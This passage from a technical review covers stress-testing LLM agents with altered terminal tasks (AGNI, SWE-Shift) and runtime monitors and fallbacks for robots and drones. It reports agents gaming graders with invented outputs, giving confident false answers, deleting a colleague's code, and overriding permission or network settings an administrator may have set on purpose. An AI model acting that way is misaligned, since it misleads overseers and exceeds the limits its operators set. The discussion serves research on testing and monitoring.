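*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a method that chooses the disturbance by looking at what a successful agent relied on. AGNI borrows from open-world learning, a field that studies how agents cope with situations they were not prepared for, mostly in robotics, simulations and games. Researchers in this field treat novelty as relative to the agent and its task. For example, a locked door is a novelty for a robot whose route leads through it but irrelevant to one going the other way. They also divide adaptation into detecting the novelty, diagnosing its cause and updating the agent's knowledge or behaviour.

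Many agents in that field have an explicit model of the world and separate components for each of these steps. A language model's expectations are not written down anywhere, so AGNI has to infer them from its runs. Suppose a task asks for a report in a directory called /workspace. AGNI would proceed as follows, with GPT-5.5 in every role:

1. **Collect successful runs.** GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
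2. **Extract an assumption.** GPT-5.5 reads the runs and a reference solution, and lists what they relied on that the instructions did not promise. One such assumption is that the agent may write to /workspace.
3. **Break it.** GPT-5.5 builds an altered container in which /workspace is read-only. The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. GPT-5.5 also writes an adapted solution, which restores write access before it saves the report.
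4. **Run both solutions.** The old one must fail and the adapted one must succeed. If the old solution still works, the change was harmless. If write access can't be restored and the report can't be saved any other way, the task has become impossible. AGNI discards the change in both cases.
5. **Try the altered task.** GPT-5.5 makes eight new attempts without seeing the adapted solution, and at least one must succeed.
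6. **Inspect the attempts.** Every successful attempt must contain a real adaptation to the change. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt tried to game the grader, the script that checks the result, for example by putting an invented report where the script looks for one.

Other changes in the collection are harder to spot. In one, the log files use a different text encoding, so a search for "ERROR" finds nothing, although the word is there. In another, a hidden setting makes an archiving command put "raw/" in front of every file name.

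The container is altered before the agent starts, so the agent never sees the old version in that run. The change is new only compared with what the agent's training led it to expect.

### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues define the adaptation gap as the success rate on the unaltered tasks minus the success rate on the altered ones. They also run a third version, in which the instructions state the change but give no advice on handling it. The share recovered is the improvement from this disclosure divided by the gap:

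$$\text{gap} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

If an agent solves 90% of the unaltered tasks, 60% of the altered tasks, and 81% of the altered tasks when the changes are disclosed, the gap is 30 percentage points, and disclosure recovers 21 of them, or 70%.

The researchers built three test sets of paired tasks: 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, a large collection of terminal tasks, 118 from TB-Lite, and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of hard, realistic ones. Seven models attempted each version five times. The table shows success rates in per cent, before and after the change:

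| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 | Share of Terminal-Bench 2 success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 | 39% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 | 53% |
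| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 | 59% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 | 67% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three sets. A model's performance on the unaltered tasks did not reliably predict how much worse it would do. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the unaltered Endless Terminals tasks but 13 points lower on the altered ones.

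The gap alone can mislead, because a weak model has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps of 14 and 12 points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 lost a sixth. GPT-5.5's gap of 9.1 points on that set is about eight tasks out of 87. AGNI can also produce up to eight variants of one task, so the pairs may not be independent.

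### Seeing a change and understanding it

On the Endless Terminals set, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Agents often failed even after noticing that something was wrong. A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled every step of the runs and found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem equally often, in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of its runs and found a working new approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.5 invented the changes and judged its own runs, an independent check of these labels would be useful.

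The recovered share also partly reflects when the agent learns of the read-only directory, not only how well it diagnoses the problem. An agent that knows from the start can plan around the directory, while one that finds out halfway also has to abandon part of its work.

Tian and colleagues separated the effect of information from that of extra effort more directly. After an agent failed, they either told it what was wrong with the tools or gave it ten more rounds without an explanation. Across five models, the explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. A hint helped less in *When Tools Fail* (2026), where it raised the average success of five models by 1 to 6 points.

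General advice can do harm. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared a message listing unfinished steps and recovery rules with a neutral message that offered one more turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.3 points and made no clear difference to two GPT-4.1 models. In a separate study of the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, it lowered success by 7.9 points. In 20 runs, GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral message. Each time, the model with the advice gave up after a service returned a request to wait one or five seconds. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. A later version of the advice, which added records of what the tools had done, led to 161 correct results in 192 runs, compared with 142 for the neutral message.

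More reasoning before each action helped some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

An agent is less likely to diagnose a change that produces no error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports 2,100 runs with faulty tools, using four models. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agent reported failure in 78% of runs. But 6% to 26% of all runs, depending on the model, ended with a confident false answer. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

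Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered its score by about 5 points, while a false description of a working tool lowered it by 21. Each figure is based on only about 20 cases. They also read 30 runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed a disturbed task after solving the original. In 27, the agent never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. A tester who injects only crashes and refusals will therefore miss some of the worst failures.

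### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to make training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on three sets of 8,000 tasks and tested it on the Endless Terminals pairs:

| Training tasks | Unaltered tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
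| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same ones | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same, with the model labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Training on ordinary tasks widened the gap, but the model lost about 80% of its successes both before and after this training, so its ability to adapt had hardly changed. Adding altered tasks to the training set reduced the loss to about 50%. Also requiring the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying reduced it to 41%.

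ECHO, a training method that also makes the model predict the terminal's output, improved success on altered tasks to 26.3% after training on ordinary tasks alone. Training on pairs brought only a small gain on TB-Lite, a set of tasks from another source, where success on altered tasks was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% after ordinary training.

Rewarding behaviour that looked right made the model perform worse. One extra reward was given for trying new fixes after the model had labelled an action as diagnosing or revising. The model then used one of these labels within two actions of a failure 88% of the time, up from 32%. But its commands failed more than twice as often, and its success rate on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

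Developers may not have to retrain the agent to handle milder changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers renamed parameters and reworded descriptions that leave a tool's function unchanged. Software that repairs faulty calls raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 72% to 81% on one test and from 58% to 81% on another. Such repairs can't help when a tool's behaviour has changed but calls to it still look valid.

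### What AGNI's filters leave out

GPT-5.5's 79.7% on Terminal-Bench 2 is its success rate on changes that it had already handled at least once. AGNI discarded a change if GPT-5.5 failed all eight attempts at it, so a change that GPT-5.5 could handle in one attempt out of ten had a 43% chance of being discarded. Kimi-2.6 might have handled some of the discarded changes, so the filter probably favours GPT-5.5 in comparisons.

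The filter that removes harmless changes has the opposite effect. AGNI keeps only changes that break the reference solution, but many real software updates break nothing that a given agent relies on. The adaptation gap therefore doesn't estimate how much an agent's success falls after a typical update.

The size of GPT-5.4-mini's gap depends partly on how the researchers selected the test pairs. They sorted candidate pairs into groups by how much the change lowered the performance of this model and a weaker one, then chose how many pairs to sample from each group.

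The changes appear relevant to models other than GPT-5.5. In 91% to 99% of runs on altered tasks, depending on the model and test set, the agent used the component that AGNI had changed. It is less certain that the changes are realistic. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the 345 changes as at least recognisable from real deployments, but it was again judging its own work.

A read-only directory may be new to the agent, but it is a known uncertainty in the sense used for the drone, because the testers put it there. A good score on a thousand such changes would not show how many others remain unlisted. AGNI's second step can still reduce the number of things nobody has considered, because it makes hidden assumptions explicit. If the drone's testers asked what every successful landing had relied on, they might write down that the camera could see the marking. They could then ask what might hide the marking,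 and glare might be among the answers. This works only for assumptions that a person or model can recognise in the records.

### Changes in the middle of a task

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in AGNI's evaluation, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and 16 other systems on programming tasks that change while the agent is working. The benchmark saves the agent's complete state partway through a task and continues from there twice, once undisturbed and once with a relevant change: a colleague edits the same code, a running program gets replaced, or the user revises the goal. Like AGNI, it includes only changes from which the agent can recover.

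| System | Success without the change | Success with the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% |

Newer models thus still have this problem, but these falls can't be compared directly with AGNI's because the changed runs had to pass additional checks, such as whether the agent had looked at the new state before editing anything. An agent could complete the original task and still fail. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed all 39 original tests, but the agent had deleted a feature that a colleague had just added. A user would rightly count this as a failure, but it is different from being unable to finish the task.

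All 17 systems scored zero on changes to tools, permissions or login sessions, but this may partly reflect tasks that were too hard even without the changes. An agent gets credit for a case only if it succeeds both with and without the change. Huang and colleagues describe two of these cases in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed both even when nothing changed.

Information helped less here than in AGNI. For five of the systems, the researchers first added a notice of the change, then added a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the share of cases that the systems solved both with and without the change by 6 to 9 percentage points, to at most 17.5%. Removing the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that outdated information in an agent's record hinders it. Additional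 computation soon stopped helping.

### When the agent should stop

An agent that restores write access to /workspace counts as a success in AGNI, but an administrator may have made the directory read-only on purpose. In one of the actual AGNI tasks, the agent has to repair a program that installs software packages, and the altered container has a setting that stops the program from looking packages up online. The successful agent deleted the setting. This was reasonable in the test, but a company could use the same setting to block unapproved software.

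Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task while violating operational constraints. Because AGNI keeps only solvable tasks, it never tests whether an agent stops when it should. Training an agent only to close the adaptation gap might teach it to treat every refusal as an obstacle to overcome.

Other tests include cases where no solution remains. According to *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Bench2Robust mixes recoverable and unrecoverable failures. Gupta withdraws a permission after the agent's first change, so the agent cannot fully complete the task, and notes that the right response may be to stop and report the denied permission. If the test measures only success rate, an agent that does this scores zero, the same as one that claims to have finished.

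The drone's test model handles this by accepting either landing or holding after a gust. Testers of a software agent can likewise write down, for each change, whether the agent may work around it, must ask first, or must stop and report. Someone has to decide which permissions the agent may restore by itself, as part of the wider decision about authorising agents whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

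## Recognising unmodelled conditions during operation

The drone's testers can test only conditions that somebody has listed or that a simulator happens to produce, so the glare from a wet pad will probably first occur in a customer's garden. The operator has to notice the glare to learn from it. One way to do so is with a runtime monitor, a component that tracks a running system and signals when conditions or behaviour leave the expected range. People can also notice what the monitor misses.

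### Signals and their blind spots

Seven kinds of signal could reveal the glare, and each has its own blind spots:

| Signal | How the glare might show | Conditions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The camera image is unlike those from earlier landings | Familiar scenes that the network handles badly, and changes the camera can't see, such as a cracked propeller |
| Disagreement among models | Several networks locate the pad in different places | Errors that the networks share, for example because all of them learned from dry pads |
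| Prediction error | The drone moves differently from what a model predicted | Mistakes that leave the motion predictable, such as a smooth descent to the wrong place |
| Violated assumption | The marking is visible less often than the safety analysis assumed | Hazards that break no written assumption |
| Near miss | The drone lands 28 cm from the centre, 2 cm inside the limit | Failures that come without warning, and margins that nobody measures |
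| Human intervention | A remote pilot takes over | Events that are too quick for the pilot or look normal on the screen |
| Outside complaint | The customer reports crushed flowers | Harm that nobody sees or bothers to report |

A complaint may be the only signal the operator gets. If glare makes the drone mistake a bright puddle in a flower bed for the landing pad, its log may still record a perfect landing. Interventions are harder to interpret because a cautious pilot will also take over from a drone that would have landed safely, so the pilot should note the reason immediately.

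### Comparing inputs with successful runs

FIPER is a monitor for robot controllers that learned from demonstrations. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built it to need no examples of failure. It uses the same measure of unfamiliarity as CureFuzz, in which a network $f$ imitates a fixed random network $g$, but trains $f$ only on successful runs. On the drone, it would work as follows:

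1. The controller's own image encoder $h$ turns the current observation $o_t$ into a list of numbers.
2. The monitor calculates the unfamiliarity score $s_t = \lVert f(h(o_t)) - g(h(o_t)) \rVert$.
3. It adds up the scores from the last $w$ decisions, $\eta_t = s_t + s_{t-1} + \dots + s_{t-w+1}$, so that a single odd image has little effect.
4. It issues a warning if $\eta_t$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma_t$.

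Testers set the threshold from successful runs. In the simplest version, they record the highest $\eta_t$ in each run and choose a level that, say, 95% of the runs never exceeded. After $n$ successful landings, the next successful one has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of producing the highest score so far. With five landings, even a threshold at the highest score would give a false alarm rate of up to 17%, and limiting the rate to 5% requires at least 19 landings.

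FIPER also measures the controller's uncertainty by having it generate many action sequences for the same observation and calculating their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right should produce two tight groups of action sequences, which have low entropy even though the groups are far apart. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the inputs are unfamiliar and the action sequences are scattered.

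Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five robot tasks, three simulated and two real, including folding a rope and pushing a chair. With the thresholds that gave the earliest useful alarms, FIPER flagged 91% of failed runs but also 35% of successful ones. A stricter type of threshold reduced these rates to 72% and 16%. With the first thresholds, letting either score alone raise the alarm flagged every failed run but also 95% of successful ones. They chose the window length and threshold type by their results on these same tasks, so performance on a new task may be worse.

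The limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the same condition for a monitor that compares a controller's successive plans. But operating conditions drift. In simulations reported in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that kept adjusting its threshold flagged 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to its target. The rate was 19% to 37% when several kinds of drift combined and failures became frequent.

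Such a monitor should also learn only from successful runs. In one set of tasks, it flagged 94% of failing runs when it updated its threshold only after successes, but only 29% when it updated after every run, presumably because the failures had been counted as normal. The drone's operator should therefore confirm where the drone landed before adding the flight to the examples of success.

### Unfamiliar input and unsafe behaviour

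An unfamiliar scene can be harmless. If a customer paints the fence purple, the camera image changes but the pad remains easy to see. A controller can also fail in a familiar scene, as when the drone missed its pad in moderate gusts because the pilots had given few demonstrations in such wind.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mismatch on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network does not control the aircraft, and the test used separate images rather than a closed loop. The input monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images.

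In the thickest simulated fog, the network made errors on 29% of the images. The monitor rejected nearly all of these, but it also rejected 94% of the images the network handled correctly. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those failures. On the uncorrupted test images, Dario and colleagues combined this monitor with a check on the aircraft's position and attitude and another on the network's internal signals. Together the three caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct results. The researchers conclude that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

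Novelty predicts failure even less reliably when a robot takes on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five novelty detectors on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that completed about half of its simulated tasks. Each detector's score was the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it let pass, so guessing would give 0.5. On tasks the detectors had not seen, four scored between 0.49 and 0.55, and the fifth scored 0.64.

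In a satellite test, by contrast, a requirement failed in familiar conditions. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite whose learned controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A monitor called BetterNet used the network's internal signals to estimate how likely the satellite was to meet both requirements.

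The satellite exceeded its 30-degree limit about 1,250 seconds into the test. BetterNet's estimate had begun to fall about 350 seconds earlier, while its separate outlier score stayed low because the situation resembled the simulations. The controller had correctly turned the satellite away from the target to protect the sensor from the Sun, so the event was not dangerous. This single event does not show how often BetterNet gives false alarms.

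### Predicting whether the drone can still stop

A monitor can ignore familiarity altogether and calculate where the present motion will lead. Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, did this for a real drone whose learned controller lands on a platform that rises and falls like a ship. Twenty times a second, their monitor calculates a stopping margin:

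$$h = (d - d_{\min}) - \frac{v^2 - v_L^2}{2a}$$

Here $d$ is the drone's height above the deck, and $d_{\min}$ = 0.263 m allows for its landing gear. $v$ is the speed at which the drone and deck approach each other, $v_L$ = 0.3 m/s is the highest acceptable touchdown speed, and $a$ = 0.7 m/s² is a cautious estimate of how hard the drone can brake. The fraction is the distance the drone needs to slow to $v_L$.

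At an approach speed of 0.8 m/s, the drone needs 0.39 m to slow down, so the margin reaches zero at a height of 0.66 m. The monitor also checks how fast the margin is shrinking and requires $\dot h + 3.6h \ge 0$, where $\dot h$ is the change in the margin per second. A drone that continues at 0.8 m/s fails this check at 0.88 m, while it still has room to slow down. After three failed checks in a row, the monitor takes control, makes the drone climb and hover, waits four seconds and lets the controller try again.

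The drone landed in all 51 trials. It landed on the first attempt in 24 of the 31 trials where a laboratory motion-capture system measured its position, but in only 10 of the 20 where it used its own camera. An aborted descent might have ended well if it had continued, so these figures don't show how many hard landings the monitor prevented.

This monitor could detect a dangerous descent even if nobody had listed its cause. But it checks only vertical motion, so it would miss the glare if the drone sank gently into the flower bed. When it relies on the camera, it is also subject to the controller's errors about where the deck is. A separate height sensor and a second way of locating the pad would make the check more independent for the delivery drone.

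A similar check can cover the drone's sideways position. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts a path, surrounds it with an error band and calculates the robustness score of the worst path inside the band. If the drone is heading for a point 20 cm from the centre of the pad and the prediction may be off by 15 cm, the drone could land 35 cm from the centre. This exceeds the 30 cm limit, so the monitor overrides the controller even though the predicted landing point is within the limit.

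A controller's prediction error can signal unmodelled conditions. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) compares each predicted state $\hat s_{t+1}$ with the state $s_{t+1}$ that follows, using $e_t = \frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$, where $n$ is the number of quantities in the state. It averages this error over a short window and compares the average with errors on recorded runs held out of training. The paper treats its threshold for this comparison as a practical guide with no guaranteed error rate, because a controller in operation reaches different states from those in the recordings.

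### Accumulating evidence against an assumption

Many small, odd movements in the same direction may show that an assumption is wrong, even though one odd movement proves little. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose calculating during operation how confident one can be that the assumptions behind a safety argument still hold.

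*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise way to test one such assumption. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average as the system runs. If these conditions hold, a flight that starts at $B$ = 0.02 has at least a 98% chance of staying safe. If $B$ is learned from data, it may start to rise on average in conditions the data did not cover.

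The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by $1 + \lambda\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in $B$ and $\lambda$ is a weight set before that change is measured. It raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$. As long as $B$ does not rise on average, the chance of any false alarm during the flight is at most $\alpha$.

With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. If $\lambda$ is 10 and $B$ rises by 0.01 at every step, each step multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and the alarm comes after 32 steps. By then, $B$ has risen from 0.02 to 0.34, still well below 1. At 20 steps a second this takes 1.6 seconds, so a sudden failure could happen before the alarm.

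Cao and colleagues stress that the alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not forecast an unsafe state. In a test with a vision-language-action model, linking these monitors to a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds to each step.

Testers also need to avoid overly exact assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a single model learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm confirming this adds no information. If the drone's wind model sets the standard deviation of gusts at 1, an actual value of 1.02 would eventually trigger a sensitive monitor. The testers should instead choose an acceptable range, perhaps 0.9 to 1.1, and look for evidence that the standard deviation has left it.

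### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 landing in 1,000 involves a truly novel condition. A monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Over 100,000 landings, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel condition | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Known conditions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, finding those 95 novel landings will take about 850 hours, or nearly nine hours each. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also start dismissing alarms without looking closely.

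The monitor is still useful. A flagged landing is almost 19 times as likely to be novel as a landing picked at random. By contrast, *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a monitor for a programming agent whose alarms were right 86% of the time, but flagging runs at random would have been right about 84% of the time because so many runs failed. An operator needs to know how common the event is before judging a monitor by its share of correct alarms.

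For half of the drone's alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Requiring two monitors to agree could help a great deal. If both had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the single monitor and made independent errors, about 27% of their joint alarms would be right, and they would still catch 90% of the novel landings. But a muddy lens could trigger both at once, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

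Reviewers can save time by grouping similar alarms and looking at a few from each group. They should start with alarms that coincide with a near miss, an intervention or a complaint. An alarm about an unfamiliar image can wait if the landing that followed was perfect, although the operator should confirm this from a separate source.

Human review is also too slow to help the drone during the landing, so the drone's immediate response must be one that the operator can tolerate for thousands of false alarms. If every alarm sent the drone home, the 4,995 false alarms would cancel 4,995 deliveries, whereas a four-second hover for each would add less than six hours of flying time in total.

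### Choosing the response

*MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) matches the response to the expected loss of performance, and demonstrates this on a small rover intended for construction sites. A neural network finds people and obstacles in the rover's camera images, and a conventional planner steers around them.

Before the rover operates, a tool adds simulated rain, dust and lens flare to test images and measures how much the object detector's recall, the share of objects it finds, declines. A second network, called a behaviour oracle, learns to predict this decline from an image. The oracle then sorts each new image into one of three categories:

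| Predicted decline in recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Little impact | Continue normally |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep further from objects |
| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop |

In one scenario, dust from a truck makes the rover slow down until the air clears. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, and the rover stops until the flare is gone. These scenarios show that the parts work together, but they do not measure how many accidents MoDALAS would prevent.

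The oracle is more useful than a plain novelty detector because the rover need not slow down for a strange image that does no harm. But the oracle has learned only about simulated conditions. It might recognise glare from a wet pad because the glare resembles lens flare, or it might wrongly predict that the glare will have little impact. MoDALAS therefore manages known uncertainty during operation, and testers would need another monitor for conditions unlike those in its simulations.

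Slowing down can also improve the information available for the next decision. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) includes commands for normal speed, slow and halt. At low speed, the vehicle needs less distance to stop, and the learned component has more time to improve its estimate.

Hobbs and colleagues describe other ways to intervene. The system can switch to a simpler controller that either finishes the mission or only performs a recovery manoeuvre. Alternatively, it can keep using the learned controller and pass its commands through a filter, which changes them only as much as needed to keep the system within fixed limits. For the drone, such a filter could cap the descent speed near the ground. It would not prevent a slow landing in the flower bed, because a filter enforces only the limits programmed into it.

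The drone can also request help from a remote pilot, provided that it can wait safely for an answer. A pilot who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation can't rescue a drone that is two seconds from hitting the ground, so the drone should climb before requesting help.

### When stopping is unsafe

The rover can stop because standing still is usually safe. But Langford and colleagues warn against halting during a high-speed turn, and MoDALAS has to wait for a state where it can safely change the rover's behaviour.

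An aeroplane can't stop in the air. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes a collision-avoidance system for military aircraft whose fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up sharply. That system takes over from a human pilot, but the same manoeuvre could serve as the fallback for a learned controller.

A satellite usually stops by entering safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this in effect suspends the mission until operators intervene, so they favour milder responses where possible. They demonstrate BetterNet's warning but leave evaluating the fallback's performance for later work.

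The delivery drone can safely cut its motors on the pad, but not ten metres above it. Hovering is safer at that height but uses up the battery. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a drone that hovers and searches when it loses sight of its landing marker. This works if the marker comes back into view, for example after a gust has tilted the camera away.

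Glare from low sun on a wet pad may last for an hour. Shankar and colleagues' drone can retry after four seconds because the deck will have moved, but the delivery drone would meet the same glare again. Its operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve enough battery for the flight home. Testers also have to check the fallback, including how it handles a gust during the climb and a lost satellite signal on the way back.

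A software agent can also cause harm by stopping. If it stops after deleting old records but before saving the new ones, the user may end up with neither. A safer fallback would finish or undo the current change before handing over to a person.

### What to record

To recreate the glare landing in a closed-loop test, the engineers need more than the camera video, because a retrained network may fly a different path. They need a description of the garden from which a simulator can draw new views. The record should contain:

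- **The starting state.** This includes the drone's position, speed, tilt, battery level and load.
- **The surroundings.** The engineers need the time, location, wind, and positions of people and objects. They can calculate the height of the sun from the time and location, but someone has to photograph the puddles before they dry.
- **The raw sensor data, with exact times.** A processed position estimate may already contain the error that the engineers are looking for, and a delay of a tenth of a second can change a landing.
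- **The controller's version and internal memory.** Shankar and colleagues' controller remembers earlier observations, and the monitor clears this memory before each retry. Without it, the same image can lead to a different command. If the controller makes random choices, the record also needs the random numbers.
- **The commands and their effects.** The drone may have received the right command and responded badly because of a damaged motor.
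- **The monitor's scores and thresholds, and everything the fallback or pilot did.** Otherwise the engineers can't tell how the controller's behaviour differed from the intervention.
- **The outcome from an independent source.** A customer's photograph can show that the drone missed the pad even if its own log says that it landed correctly.

A software agent's environment includes files, permissions, program versions and replies from outside services. A copy of the container preserves the first three, but the replies must be recorded separately because a website may return something different the next day.

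Hobbs and colleagues' satellite flight shows why the starting state matters. They could not know the satellite's starting state precisely before the flight, so their earlier simulations gave only trends and expected limits. Afterwards, they reran the simulations from the actual starting state, and the simulated orientation mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the real one. The largest differences occurred while the satellite was settling after large turns.

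The drone must already be recording when the alarm sounds, because the cause may have passed by then. It can continuously overwrite a short recording and save it when a monitor responds, but this would lose the five novel landings in 100,000 that the monitor misses. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged landings would have only about a 5% chance of including any of those five. It would be better to keep recordings of every landing for a few weeks, so that engineers still have the recording when a customer complains about a landing and can turn it into a test.

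## Updating the tests with what operation reveals

A customer sent the operator a photograph of the delivery drone in a flower bed, although the drone's log records a perfect landing. Engineers could retrain the network on pictures of wet pads within days. But unless they also add glare from wet pads to the tests, they won't know whether the retraining fixed the problem or whether it made the drone worse at handling wind.

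### From one landing to a new test

The engineers have six things to do:

1. **Reproduce the event.** They rebuild the garden, the puddles and the low sun in a simulator, until the simulated drone also lands in the flower bed.
2. **Find the assumption that failed.** They change one condition at a time and see which changes make the failure disappear.
3. **Add the condition to the test model.** The new entry names the source (a marking hidden by glare), the acceptable outcomes (landing on the pad, holding or flying home) and the evidence.
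4. **Vary it.** They change the garden, the wind, the height of the sun and the size of the puddles to get a family of tests.
5. **Repair the controller.** They can retrain the network or give the drone a second way to locate the pad. Until that is ready, they can ground the drone when low sun follows rain.
6. **Rerun the old and new tests.** They run both versions of the network in identical conditions to see which landings changed. If the number of successes in 200 old tests falls from 196 to 190, eight landings may have got worse and two better, and the engineers should look at all ten.

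*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) explains that replaying a flight's logged commands in a simulator can produce a different flight, because the simulated drone's weight, motors and sensors differ from the real one's and nobody knows the exact wind. The paper's tool, Surrealist, searches for simulator settings that bring the simulated path as close as possible to the real one, then alters those settings to make the flight harder. In experiments that varied the obstacles around a drone, the tool reproduced a real flight accurately and found similar flights that became unstable or ended in a crash. The drone used PX4, a conventional autopilot rather than a learned controller.

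A matching path does not prove a matching cause, since a strong gust could also put the simulated drone in the flower bed. Suppose the engineers simulate 20 landings in each of four conditions and count the successes:

| | High sun | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Dry pad | 20 | 20 |
| Wet pad | 20 | 6 |

In these invented results, the drone fails only when the pad is wet and the sun is low, so testing each condition separately would have missed the problem. The failed assumption is that the camera can see the marking. If the engineers write it down in this general form, they may also think of other things that could hide the marking, such as snow and fallen leaves.

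### What a recording can test

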